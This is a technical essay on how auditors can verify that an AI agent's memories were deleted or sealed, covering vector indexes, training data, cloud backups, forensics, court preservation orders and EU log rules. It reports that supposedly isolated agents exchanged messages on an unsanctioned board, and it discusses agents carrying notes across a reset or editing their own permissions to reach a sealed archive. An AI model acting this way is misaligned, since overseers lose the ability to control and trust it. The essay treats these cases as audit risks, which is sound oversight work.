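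In one experiment, researchers stored 500 invented health records and chose 18 as targets. For each target, they found a query that returned it first, deleted the target, repeated the query and measured how far the average of the top five embeddings had moved. The median shift was 0.1522, compared with 0.0412 when they deleted a record from the same cluster that was outside the top five. Deleting the target caused the larger shift in 53 of 54 comparisons. With five queries, they could detect the effect in 61.1 per cent of cases.

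These figures compare results before and after the deletion. The top five would change even in a perfect index, because another record takes the deleted one's place. Replacing one of five embeddings moves their average by a fifth of the distance between the old and new ones. A shift of 0.1522 corresponds to a distance of about 0.76, which is plausible for two different records in the same cluster. The comparison record was never in the top five, so its deletion would change less.

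A further experiment supports this explanation. When Mukkuzhi and colleagues rebuilt the whole index without the deleted record, the shift stayed at exactly 0.1522. They conclude that rebuilding doesn't repair the damage, but the new index never contained the record, so the shift can't come from old links. They also report that their repair method reduced the shift to 0.0012, which is hard to explain if the deleted record was in the first set of results and missing from the second. The experiment appears to measure mainly the record's absence. An observer who ran the same queries before and after deletion could notice that something had gone, but this doesn't show that the system retained it.

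A memory limit should not count such shifts, because removing any useful memory changes later results. Old links in the index may still matter, since they could in principle carry a little information about a deleted record. The remedy is to require the operator to rebuild the index from the surviving records. If the operator fixes the insertion order and the random choices, the auditor can build the same index from a copy of those records and compare the hashes of the two indexes.

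### From stored memory to training data

Training takes a memory out of the store altogether. If Alice allows the operator to train on her data, her message might go through these steps:

1. On day 3, the operator exports her conversation to a separate training system.
2. On day 5, software removes her name and account number and filters out text it recognises as sensitive. It may not recognise a five-digit number as a door code.
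3. On day 10, the operator freezes the collected examples as a dataset, called a snapshot, so that the engineers know exactly what they are training on.
4. On day 20, fine-tuning begins and the software starts adjusting the model's weights.

On day 30, the operator deletes Alice's message from the memory store. The export, the snapshot and the partly trained model are unaffected.

An auditor could still check several things if the operator prepared for it. The most useful is a manifest with one line for each example in the snapshot, giving its record number, date and hash. The hash includes a secret random value so that nobody can guess the code from it. The operator combines the lines in a Merkle tree and gives the auditor the root before training starts, so the operator can't remove Alice's line later without being detected. If the lines are sorted by record number, the operator can also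 prove that a record is absent by showing the lines on either side of where it would be, provided somebody has checked that the whole list is in order.

Checking a cut-off date takes even less work. If the auditor received the root before day 0, the snapshot can't contain a message that Alice had not yet sent. For later snapshots, the operator can keep an exclusion list of the numbers of all records it has deleted. The auditor then only has to check that none of those numbers appear in a new manifest, without reading anybody's messages.

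These checks have two weaknesses. First, a manifest shows what was in the declared dataset, but the operator could have trained on something else. Ruling that out requires attested hardware or a trusted rerun of the training. Second, the checks depend on a link between Alice and her example, which the removal of names in step 2 is meant to cut. The operator could keep the record numbers and let a third party hold the table that matches them to accounts, but the examples would then be easier to trace back to people.

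### What the providers promise about deleted chats

The large providers' published policies mostly don't extend deletion to data that have already entered training. If users of Anthropic's consumer products allow it to train on their chats, Anthropic separates the chats from the user's identity and filters or obscures sensitive data. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, it may keep the de-identified data in its training systems for up to five years. Anthropic will not train future models on a chat the user deletes, but the chat stays in training runs already in progress and in finished models. The policy doesn't explain how Anthropic finds a deleted chat among data it has separated from the user's identity. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that it may also use chats flagged for safety review, including to train models that enforce its rules.

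OpenAI states that it may train on both chats and memories from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and it describes the opt-out as covering new conversations. When a user opts out with Anthropic, it also stops using previously stored chats in future training runs. In *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises to delete a chat from its systems within 30 days unless security or legal obligations require it to keep the chat, or it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account.

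Google has made a similar exception for Gemini. Google (2025) said that conversations its human reviewers had seen would remain for up to three years even if the user deleted them, because it stored them separately from the account. Terms.Law, a legal information site, still lists this rule in its summary of Gemini's terms. Google (2026) lets users decide whether their activity helps improve its AI, but this setting doesn't stop it from anonymising chats to improve its services.

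The exceptions for de-identified data matter most for Alice. Removing her name protects her if the rest of the text doesn't identify her, but a message that gives her address and door code is just as dangerous without her name. Once the operator unlinks the message from her account, neither she nor an auditor can ask for that copy.

### After the weights have changed

Deleting the message no longer helps once the operator has trained on it, because the weights don't contain a separate record to delete. In each training step, the software uses a batch of examples to calculate a small adjustment to a very large number of weights:

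new weights = old weights − η × g

Here g is the direction of adjustment calculated from the batch, and η is the step size. Even if the operator had saved the g from Alice's batch, adding it back later would not undo the training, because every later step started from weights that her batch had already changed. Those steps would have been different without her message.

The reliable remedy is to retrain without the message, starting from a copy of the weights saved before it entered training. An auditor can check this if the operator committed to the earlier weights with a hash and supplies a manifest for the new run. Retraining a large model for one user is rarely affordable, though an operator could collect deletion requests and apply them all in the next scheduled run. Cheaper methods edit the finished weights to reduce the influence of particular examples, but Ohrimenko notes that researchers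 have shown the supposedly forgotten data can sometimes still be extracted.

A model may be unable to repeat a message it was trained on. A code that appears once among millions of examples may leave no recoverable trace. The auditor can test this by running the model with an empty memory store and asking for the code. Any correct answer beyond chance must then come from the weights. A failure to answer is again only weak evidence that the weights don't contain the code.

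Whether the model can recite a particular sentence matters less for a rule against learning after deployment. An operator could fine-tune a model on six months of saved skills, clear the memory store and report a complete reset, but the agent would keep much of what it had learned. An auditor can detect the changed weights by comparing their hash with the one registered before release.

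## Whether an auditor can find every stored copy

Suppose the parties agree on the wide reading, so that Alice's message, the summary, the fact and the profile entry must all be deleted. A complete lineage gives the auditor a list of these memories, but it doesn't show where each one is stored. The memory software manages only some of the places where copies are stored.

Finding every stored copy matters most when an auditor relies on logs, receipts or a search of the database, because these can confirm a deletion only in places that somebody has listed. Destroying an encryption key or overwriting a whole machine makes part of the search unnecessary.

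### What happens when an operator deletes data in the cloud

Many operators rent storage from a cloud provider, which keeps several copies of the data (replicas) so that the data survives if a disk fails. According to Google Cloud (2024), these copies may be in one place or spread across regions or worldwide, and its systems automatically move data between machines and buildings. The operator of Alice's assistant therefore can't tell which disks hold her message. Even if it could, it couldn't give those disks to an auditor, because they may also hold other customers' data. Microsoft, for example, uses software to separate customers on shared systems.

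Many databases also postpone the removal itself. An append-only storage engine never changes a record in place. It writes a new entry that overrides the old one, and tidies up later. Alice's message might go through these steps:

1. On day 0, the database writes the message to file A.
2. On day 30, the operator deletes the message, and the database writes a deletion marker to file B.
3. A search now returns nothing, because the marker in file B overrides the message in file A. The door code is still in file A.
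4. Some time later, a process called compaction merges the two files into file C and leaves out both the message and the marker.
5. The system frees the space that file A occupied, and new data eventually overwrite it.

Google uses compaction to clear deleted records from its Bigtable database. Compaction takes a lot of computing resources because it rewrites all the records that should stay, so Google runs it at intervals. Deleted data takes even longer to disappear from backups. These contain snapshots, each preserving the state of a whole system at one moment, and Google normally lets a snapshot expire as a whole instead of editing one customer's data out of it.

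If the operator deleted Alice's memories from Google Cloud on day 30, Google's published times would give this schedule:

| Stage | Google's stated time | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the data for deletion | Usually at once, with a target of 24 hours | Day 30 or 31 |
| Recovery period, in case of mistakes | Up to 30 days, depending on the service | Until about day 60 |
| Removal from active systems | About two months after the request | About day 90 |
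| Expiry from backups | Within about six months (180 days) of the request | Day 210 |

The commitment is six months, although the work generally takes two. Microsoft 365 has similar limits of up to 30 days after a user deletes content and up to 180 days after a subscription ends. In an archived article about its Azure cloud, Microsoft wrote that new data rarely took more than two days to overwrite freed disk space, depending on how full and busy the server was.

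When an auditor arrives on day 31, this process is still near its start, and somebody could still restore the message. An operator on such a service could not guarantee that ordinary deletion would remove every copy by day 30. To meet that deadline, it would have to encrypt the memories from the start and destroy the key. Google does this in Cloud Storage so that it doesn't have to wait for new data to overwrite the old. A rule that allows ordinary deletion needs one deadline for live systems and a later one for backups.

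Some products keep data indefinitely after a delete request unless the request is specific enough. In Amazon's S3 storage service, an operator can turn on versioning, which preserves old versions of each file. A simple delete request then only adds a marker, which makes the service "behave as if the object is deleted", according to AWS's *Working with delete markers*. To remove the file itself, the operator has to name the version in the request, as AWS's *DeleteObject* specifies. Google Cloud keeps deleted files for seven days by default, and nobody can remove them permanently during that time. This protects customers against accidental and malicious deletion, but it delays an operator that wants the data gone immediately.

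Automatic expiry can be late too. AWS's *Working with expired items and time to live (TTL)* says that expired records in its DynamoDB database remain readable until a background process deletes them, typically within a few days, unless the operator filters them out. An auditor who queried such a database on day 31 might find the door code even though the operator had set the expiry date correctly.

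### Why an operator can prove that it has a file but not that it lacks one

Proving that data are still in storage is a solved problem. Suppose an operator wants to show that it still has an archive of a million blocks. The auditor needs only the archive's Merkle root. The auditor picks random block numbers, and the operator returns those blocks with the hashes that connect them to the root. If the operator had lost 1 per cent of the archive, an auditor who made 460 requests would detect the loss with a probability of 99 per cent, since 0.99⁴⁶⁰ is about 0.01. Cryptographers have developed this idea into protocols called provable data possession and proofs of retrievability.

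No protocol does the reverse, because an operator that still has the file can always answer as if it didn't.

Overwriting under challenge comes closest to accounting for every stored copy, but it requires a machine with a known storage capacity, and a cloud account has no fixed capacity. If the auditor tried to fill the account with random data, the provider would allocate more disks.

### Where the door code ends up

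Suppose Alice's operator uses a database, a vector index, a server for the model and a monitoring system, and on day 30 it deletes her memories with each product's ordinary delete function. The code could still be in any of these places:

| Place | Why a copy is there | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Free database pages | The database marked the space as reusable without clearing it | When new data overwrite it or the operator compacts the database |
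| Vector index | The software hid the embedding but left it in the file | When someone rebuilds the index |
| Attention cache | The model processed text that contained the code | When new text overwrites it or the memory is cleared |
| Application logs | The software recorded a prompt, an error or an old version | When the log expires, if it has an expiry date |
| Backups | The operator or its provider copied the whole system | Within about six months at Google Cloud |
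| Human-review queue | The service selected the conversation for staff to check | After up to three years for some Gemini chats |

In their experiment with the smaller model, Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets and then deleted the messages in the ordinary way. All 35 secrets were still in free pages of the database, SQLite, which many applications use for local storage.

They also tested mem0 with its default storage settings. After six user messages containing three secrets, it had written 11 memories. The researchers then searched for the relevant memories, as a user or operator would, and deleted all three that matched. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still on disk, in mem0's history database and in the vector store's files. In a run with 60 messages, they deleted 20 memories and found six secrets in the history afterwards. An auditor who used only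 mem0's search would have passed both deletions.

The history database is easy to miss because it is meant to record changes, so a developer may not think of it as memory. Error reports that quote the prompt that caused the error and monitoring records of slow requests are easy to miss for the same reason. Such logs usually have their own retention periods. OpenClaw avoids this problem by leaving message content out of its audit ledger, but an operator has to make the same choice for every log it keeps.

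A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates a set of values for each. It keeps these values in an attention cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them as the conversation continues. Some services also save them between requests that begin with the same text, which is known as prompt caching. If Alice's profile is at the start of every prompt, the cached values may have been calculated from her door code, 74200. A search for "74200" wouldn't find them because they are not stored as text.

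Chats kept for human review have the longest published retention period. In 2025, Google allowed three years for Gemini chats its reviewers had seen, about 36 times Alice's 30-day limit. OpenAI promises, with exceptions, to erase a deleted chat within 30 days, but even that would let it keep a chat deleted on day 30 until day 59. Copies exported for training follow a separate schedule.

### Turning deleted embeddings back into text

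Vector indexes often hide a deleted embedding instead of removing it, because removal would break some of the links that searches follow. To test what remains, Chakraborttii and colleagues loaded 5,000 Wikipedia articles, shortened to 512 characters each, into three products, deleted 500 of them and examined the files directly.

| Product | Effect of the deletion | What they could extract |
|---|---|---|
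| ChromaDB | Changed a separate table but not the index file | All 500 deleted embeddings, almost identical to the originals |
| FAISS | None, because the index type they used has no delete function | All 5,000 embeddings |
| Weaviate | Increased disk use from 52.5 to 55.4 MB | Nothing, because they couldn't read its file format |

The evidence is strongest for ChromaDB, which reported a successful deletion but left the embeddings unchanged. FAISS returned an error when the researchers tried to delete anything, so users could see that the deletion had failed. For Weaviate, the researchers saw that the files had grown and inferred that the deleted embeddings were still in them. That is plausible, but the growth doesn't prove it.

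The researchers then used Vec2Text, a program that guesses a text, calculates its embedding and revises the guess to bring the embedding closer to the target. The recovered text was far from word-for-word, scoring 0.207 on ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. But it often contained identifying details. From 98 biographies of living people, the program recovered 25.5 per cent of the names and 46.4 per cent of the places. From 1,000 invented patient records, it recovered 49.9 per cent of surnames and 28 per cent of diagnoses. Chance does not explain the recovered surnames, because none of the names the program produced from 200 random embeddings matched a patient's surname.

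Results varied greatly with the type of text. Without further training, the program recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. It also recovered none of the dates of birth or record numbers in the invented patient records. This suggests that it might reveal that Alice had mentioned a door, but not what the code was.

An attacker who can guess the wording can do better by comparing the deleted embedding with the embeddings of many candidate sentences. In Ameur and colleagues' smaller experiment, this method picked out the true sentence from 99 decoys in 26 of 35 cases. For a five-digit code, an attacker could try all 100,000 possibilities, though the success rate would probably be lower because there would be far more candidates and they would differ only in the digits. Even so, an embedding that can't be turned back into a number may be enough to confirm a guess.

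Chakraborttii and colleagues needed about 31 milliseconds per record to recover text from deleted embeddings, so one graphics processor could process a million of them in under nine hours. They recovered equally good text from an old backup of the index. Rebuilding the index removes the embeddings from the live system but not from copies made earlier. The researchers' remedy, a new key for each period, doesn't protect those copies either, because it encrypts the embeddings only at deletion.

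Search times might also reveal to an outside auditor that embeddings were hidden rather than removed. In an index of 1,000 articles, a search took 34.8 microseconds both before and after deletions that only hid the embeddings, but 33.3 microseconds after real removal. The auditor would need measurements from before the deletion, and ordinary internet delays would easily mask a difference of 1.5 microseconds. An auditor with access to the files can instead compare the number of embeddings in the index with the number of live records. In the ChromaDB test, this comparison would have shown 5,000 embeddings for 4,500 records.

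### Deleted conversations in a phone's working memory

Some assistants run entirely on the user's phone, which avoids the cloud provider and its backups, but the phone keeps unintended copies too. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* (Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues) describes ORISA, a Georgia Institute of Technology tool that recovers deleted conversations from such apps. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has accepted the paper (Oygenblik, *ORISA Accepted to IEEE SP 2026*, 2026).

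The researchers began with an app called Iris, which stored no conversations on disk. When they deleted a chat, the app discarded its pointer to the attention cache but left the cached values in working memory. They then tested ten Android apps, each with three small models and two sizes of context window (256 and 512 tokens), which makes 60 configurations. In each one they did the following:

1. They gave the model invented project notes until the conversation exceeded 1,000 tokens, so that the oldest notes no longer fitted in the context window.
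2. They deleted the conversation in the app.
3. They copied the app's working memory and searched it for tokens and cached values.

In all 60 configurations, ORISA recovered everything that had been in the context window. It also recovered some older text that the model could no longer use. In the detailed results, it recovered an average of 38.0 per cent of the older tokens and 32.6 per cent of their cached values. The abstract instead gives 32.60 and 38.59 per cent, the second of which is the average for a single app.

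Xu and colleagues then loaded the recovered cache into a fresh copy of the same model, with a larger context window, and asked it to list the notes. It listed 46 on average, while only 27 had been in the original window. They describe this as recovering 169.6 per cent of the knowledge, relative to the original window. They had given the models an average of 94 notes, so the fresh copy recalled about half.

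An auditor should rely on the recovered tokens, which convert directly into the original text, and treat the revived model's answers with caution. The model might give a door code that Alice never mentioned. In a separate test, revived sessions made up answers to 26 of 150 questions about information that nobody had provided. The original sessions did the same, so the errors came from the models, not the recovery.

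The method works only if the app is still running and no later conversation has overwritten the memory. The researchers also had full administrative access to their phone. A conversation from day 0 is unlikely to survive in working memory until day 31, but the relevant date is when the assistant last used the information. If it retrieved the door code from its notes an hour before the operator deleted them, the code might still be in the cache when the auditor arrives.

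ORISA does not show how long caches last on servers. A busy server reuses its memory quickly, but an operator that saves caches to disk creates another store that needs its own deletion procedure.

### Copies outside the declared memory store

Other software on a device can also keep what an app has deleted. Schneier (2026), in *FBI Extracts Deleted Signal Messages from iPhone Notification Database*, described a case in which investigators recovered deleted messages from the encrypted messaging app Signal. According to Landes, in *The FBI Just Recovered “Disappearing” Signal Chats From a Phone*, the iPhone's operating system had stored previews of the messages for its notifications, and these remained after the app was gone. If Alice's assistant sent her a notification containing the door code, her phone might keep a copy too, and an audit of the operator's servers would not find it.

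An agent can itself copy a code from its memory into a calendar entry or an email to a plumber. The memory software would have no record of that copy, because the agent would have made it with ordinary tools. Destroying the operator's encryption keys wouldn't make the copy unreadable, because the calendar and email services store the text separately.

Agents may also exchange information in places nobody intended them to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

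An audit of only the declared memory store can support a claim about that store, but it can't confirm that an agent carried nothing across a reset, because the agent may be able to read its old notes somewhere else. Questioning the operator may not reveal those notes, since even an honest operator can be mistaken about where its agent has written. The auditor also needs a list of every tool and location the agent could write to before the reset and read from afterwards.

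### Whether an inventory makes the search finite

Supporters of ordinary audits can reply that software needs a disk, a database account or a network connection to write data, and somebody configured each of these. If the operator lists every place data can go, including logs, caches, backups and outside services, and blocks everything else, the auditor has a finite number of places to check. The list would also give the longest time each may keep data.

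Such an inventory would also show when the last copy should be gone. The lifetimes have to be added up along each route, because one store may copy from another. Suppose the assistant uses the door code on day 29 and a log records it. The log keeps entries for 30 days, and a backup that includes the log lasts for 180 days. If the operator makes the last such backup just before the log entry expires, the code may remain until

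29 + 30 + 180 = day 239

The auditor does this for every route and takes the latest date. The calculation fails if a route forms a loop. If the operator restores an old backup to the live system, the code returns and new logs and backups can copy it again. A loop also forms if the agent rewrites an old memory as a new one with its own 30-day limit. The operator has to break every loop, for example by applying a list of past deletions to any backup it restores.

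A closed boundary is practical for an agent that only searches a company's documents. It is much harder for a personal assistant, which is useful because it can send emails, book appointments and use other companies' services. The parties would have to agree which outside copies count, or limit the tools the assistant can use with certain memories.

The operator's engineers are the obvious people to write the inventory, but they can list only the stores they know about, so someone else has to check it. In 2025, European authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests and found that some could not locate all the data a request covered.

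An auditor could find some of the stored copies by planting a secret. The auditor gives the agent a unique string, lets the system run for a few weeks and then searches every disk, log and backup for it, including those missing from the inventory. The string needs to be long, because a five-digit code would occur by chance about once in every terabyte of random data, and encrypted or compressed files look random. An invented string of 16 characters would practically never occur by chance. A plain text search would still miss embeddings and paraphrases, and it would miss compressed or encrypted copies unless the auditor could open them. The search is also limited to systems the operator lets the auditor access.

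The cloud provider could also help check the inventory, because it has records of the storage accounts, databases and snapshots that the operator pays for. AWS notes, for example, that expired DynamoDB records count towards storage costs until they are deleted. An auditor could compare the bill with the inventory and ask about any storage missing from the inventory. This would probably reveal a forgotten snapshot without the auditor having to read anyone's data.

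Checking a cloud provider's records, such as its bills, is valuable only if the provider is independent of the operator. Google and Microsoft run AI assistants on their own clouds, so their bills would be internal records. A provider's records cover only its own customers' accounts, so they would not reveal a copy that the operator stored with another provider under a different company's name. Confirming that data can't leave through an unlisted connection would also require outside monitoring, for example with network taps.

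## Whether the memory must cease to exist or only be out of the agent's reach

An auditor has to find every stored copy of a memory only if the limit requires that no copy exist, which depends on the limit's purpose. A privacy rule protects Alice from anyone who might read her door code, including the operator's staff and a thief who breaks in next year, so the operator complies only when nobody can read the code. A limit on what an agent may learn is meant to restrict what the agent can do, so the operator complies if the agent can neither read the memory nor be influenced by it, even if a copy remains in a locked archive.

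Each rule can be broken while the other is satisfied:

| Situation on day 31 | Privacy rule | Limit on learning |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can still read the profile entry with the code | Broken | Broken |
| Only the operator's lawyers can read an archived copy | Broken, unless a legal exception applies | Satisfied |
| The assistant keeps a skill it developed in Alice's chats, with no details about her | Satisfied | Broken |
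| No readable copy exists, and nobody has the keys to the encrypted ones | Satisfied | Satisfied |

Archived memories can influence an agent that has no access to them. The operator could use them to fine-tune the agent's next version, choose between two versions, or write better standing instructions. The archive therefore has to be inaccessible to the people and programs that make the agent, as well as to the agent itself.

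Security researchers use the term "noninterference" for a strict version of this requirement. Given the same weights, input and random choices, the agent's output must be the same whatever the archive contains:

output(input, archive A) = output(input, archive B)

An auditor can test whether an archive is out of the agent's reach by disconnecting it, or replacing it with meaningless data, and repeating some recorded tasks. If the system can otherwise reproduce its outputs exactly, a changed output would show that the agent can still reach the archive. An unchanged output shows only that the agent didn't use the archive for those tasks, and the test can't detect earlier training on the archive.

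### How an operator could seal an archive

Public-key encryption allows a system to fill an archive that it cannot open. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decryption requires a matching private key, which the operator keeps on a separate system under different staff. Alice's memories might go through these steps on day 30:

1. The memory software creates a random key and encrypts the message, the summary, the fact and the profile entry with it.
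2. It encrypts the random key with the archive's public key.
3. It writes both results to the archive, where it has permission to add files but not to read them.
4. It removes the four memories from the live store and erases its copy of the random key.

If the memory only has to be out of the agent's reach, the auditor has to list everything the agent can read, instead of every place where a copy might exist. This list is usually shorter, because a program needs a credential or an open connection to read data. A copy in last month's backup matters only if the agent can open the backup or somebody restores it.

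The access rules show which accounts may read the archive. The auditor should export these rules from the storage system, since a policy document may be out of date, and trace every group and role to the accounts that belong to it. The auditor should also check who can change the rules, because an agent that can't read the archive but can edit its permissions could give itself access.

The access rules may not work as written, so the auditor should also try to read the archive with the agent's credentials. The storage system should refuse the attempt and record it. The auditor should repeat the test with the accounts used for training and for restoring backups. No single administrator should control both the agent and the archive's private key.

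Finally, the operator should log every read, with the person's name and a reason, such as a court order number. The auditor can make a test read and check that it appears in the log. The log works only if every read has to pass through the point that records it.

This evidence should be enough to catch a careless operator. A covertly cheating operator could keep a second, undeclared copy on an unplugged drive. That would defeat every check of a privacy deletion, but under a limit on learning the copy is harmless until the agent uses it. Some of the agent's outputs will then depend on the hidden memories. An auditor could rerun a sample of outputs on trusted computers, using only the registered weights, the registered program and the permitted memories. Outputs that drew on the hidden copy should fail to match. This check would miss an undeclared agent running elsewhere, because its outputs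 would never be in the sample.

### Keeping one customer's memory from another

Compartmentalization applies the same requirement to memories that are still in use. On day 10 the operator may lawfully hold Alice's door code, but another customer's assistant must not be able to read it. Ding and colleagues call this the scope of a memory, meaning the users, groups, tasks, tools or times for which it may be used. Expiry is then one kind of scope, a time limit on use.

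They also list "scope non-expansion" among the properties that a persistent agent should preserve. For a derived memory, a natural reading is that nobody may use it who could not have used all of its sources:

scope(derived memory) ⊆ scope(source 1) ∩ … ∩ scope(source k)

If an agent writes a lesson based on both Alice's chats and another customer's, the two scopes may not overlap. In that case, nobody is allowed to use the lesson until someone has reviewed it and approved a wider scope. A shared layer of general knowledge drawn from many customers breaks this rule by design, so an auditor should check that layer early.

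The strength of the separation depends on how the operator enforces it. In a weak design, one database holds everyone's memories, and the software adds a filter such as "customer = Alice" to each search. If the software omits the filter from even one search, it exposes every customer's memories. In a stronger design, the process that serves a customer has credentials only for that customer's memories, so a faulty search can't return anyone else's.

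An auditor could test the separation in several ways:

- Use one customer's credentials to request another's memory by its record number, which avoids the search and its filters.
- Give each of 50 test accounts a unique marker, then look in every account's replies and stored memories for the other 49. This covers 50 × 49 = 2,450 combinations of source and recipient.
- Inspect shared components such as caches, search indexes and any folder or message board that several agents can write to.
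- Repeat the tests after a software update or a restored backup.

The auditor can test the separation between one customer's tasks in the same way, using tasks in place of accounts. Alice might want her shopping agent to have no access to her medical notes. Even if none of the 2,450 combinations leaks, the auditor can't treat them as independent trials, because they all use the same software. The result is good evidence about the ordinary search path but provides little evidence about rare routes, such as a support tool that can open any account.

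### Who needs the records to survive

Incident investigators need records of what was in an agent's memory when it acted. If Alice's assistant gives her door code to a stranger on day 25 and its memory expires on day 30, an investigator who arrives on day 40 may be unable to work out why it did so. Courts need evidence that one side would rather not produce. Auditors checking a memory limit also need records, because an operator that deletes everything also deletes the proof that it complied.

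But the records can contain what the operator was supposed to delete. For example, mem0's history database kept the text of deleted memories. Ding and colleagues count audit records as part of an agent's persistent state. An agent that can read its own log, perhaps to diagnose a fault, can recover a deleted memory from it. Logs that include the content of memories therefore belong in the sealed archive.

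### The preservation order in *New York Times v. Microsoft*

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was deleting some of the logs, partly because users had asked it to.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set the deleted chats apart or anonymise them. On 13 May, her *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until the court decided otherwise. The order covered data even if a user had asked for its deletion or a privacy law might require it.

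According to OpenAI's public account, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered products including the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of OpenAI's API. The Enterprise and Edu versions were exempt. Customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their data. An order to stop deleting data has no effect on data an operator doesn't keep or keys it has already destroyed, but it can forbid the operator from destroying keys it still has.

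In its objection, OpenAI (2025) called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and argued that it disregarded the privacy decisions of hundreds of millions of users. Wang had already told the parties that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports his view that one could infer some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If he is right, a court that sees only the surviving chats sees a biased sample.

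OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted data lasted 136 days. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), entered in October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also continue to preserve logs from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers listed. The stipulation sets no date for destroying the data.

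If an American user deleted a chat in June 2025, it disappeared from the account at once. Asking ChatGPT would not have revealed a copy, but OpenAI may still have one. Lightcap describes a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team can access, and only to meet legal obligations. If the description is accurate, this system would satisfy a limit on learning, but not a user who wanted the chat to be gone. Lightcap doesn't say who audits the team.

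The parties still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the order. In their motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI continued to delete logs and therefore had to replace over a million of the 20 million chats selected as evidence. They quote Wang as referring in February 2026 to an "ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied. In August, Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denies any violation.

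Proving that data was kept is much easier than proving it was deleted, yet even proving retention became a long dispute. If the court had received a Merkle root of the segregated records every evening, it could have detected later removals from the archive, but not the deletion of chats that never entered it.

### Log-keeping duties in the EU

Before any dispute arises, the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to keep logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A personal assistant like Alice's would usually fall outside this class.

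| Provision | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | The provider, which develops the system or has it developed | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| AI Act, Article 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
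| GDPR, Article 17 | The controller | Erase personal data on request, with exceptions such as legal obligations and legal claims |

These AI Act duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

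The six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply if data-protection law provides otherwise, and the right to erasure does not apply if a legal obligation requires the data. Operators can avoid most of the conflict between the two laws because Article 12 generally requires a record of events, not of everything people typed. The operator of a high-risk agent could erase the text of a memory and keep the log entry that records its deletion, though that entry may still be personal data if it can be linked to someone. The conflict is harder to avoid in remote biometric identification, because the Act requires those logs to include the input data that led to a match.

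The GDPR also provides for something close to a sealed archive. Under Article 18, a person can sometimes ask for "restriction" instead of erasure, for example if she needs the data for a legal claim and the controller no longer needs it. The controller may then store the data but otherwise use it only with her consent, for legal claims or for a few other purposes.

### Logs that contain only hashes

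An operator can also log a hash of each memory instead of its text. Anyone who later obtains a text can hash it and check whether it matches a logged memory. But a plain hash doesn't hide short or guessable content. A laptop can compute at least a million hashes per second, so trying all 100,000 possible door codes takes at most a tenth of a second.

Hashing a whole sentence helps little. An attacker who tries 1,000 phrasings of "Alice's door code is 74200" with every possible code needs 100 million hashes, which take less than two minutes. A date of birth in the past century has only about 36,500 possible values. A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion, but a laptop can try them all in under three hours.

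Some systems add a random value, called a salt, to the text before hashing it. If the log shows the salt, the attacker simply includes it in each guess. To hide the content, the value has to be long and secret:

c = H(r, m)

m is the memory, r is a secret random 256-bit value, and c is the only part that goes into the log. Someone who has r and m can confirm that they produce c. Without r, an attacker would have to guess both r and the memory. When the memory expires, the operator destroys r. The auditor can still verify the log because its hash chain covers c, not m. Each entry needs its own r so that the operator can make one entry unreadable without affecting the rest. The auditor still has the usual problem of confirming that the operator destroyed r.

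A log of this kind can show when an operator wrote, read and deleted something, but not what the memory contained. A hash only confirms a text that somebody already has, so the publishers in New York could not have used a list of hashes to find their articles.

Removing identifying details from the text keeps more of its value, but it is hard to judge how much to remove. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI's first version of the 20 million chats had over 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions about five weeks later.

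### Splitting the key and setting a date for its destruction

If the content has to survive for a time, the operator and the auditor can each hold a share of the archive's key. The software picks a random string R as long as the key K. It gives R to the auditor and K ⊕ R to the operator, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. With a four-bit key:

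K = 1011, R = 0110, K ⊕ R = 1101

Combining 0110 and 1101 in the same way gives 1011 again. Either share alone is compatible with all 16 possible keys, so someone who holds only one share learns nothing about K. Real keys are much longer, but the method is the same.

The auditor has to take part each time someone opens the archive, so it doesn't need the operator's log to know about it. The archive should have many keys, for example one per month, because whoever combines two shares learns the whole key and can open everything it protects. Splitting the key can't remove copies made earlier, but it protects against an operator that later changes its mind and against a thief who breaks into only one of the two organisations. If either party loses its share, the archive becomes unreadable. Giving a court a third share, and making any two shares sufficient, would prevent this but would also let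 the operator and the court open the archive without the auditor.

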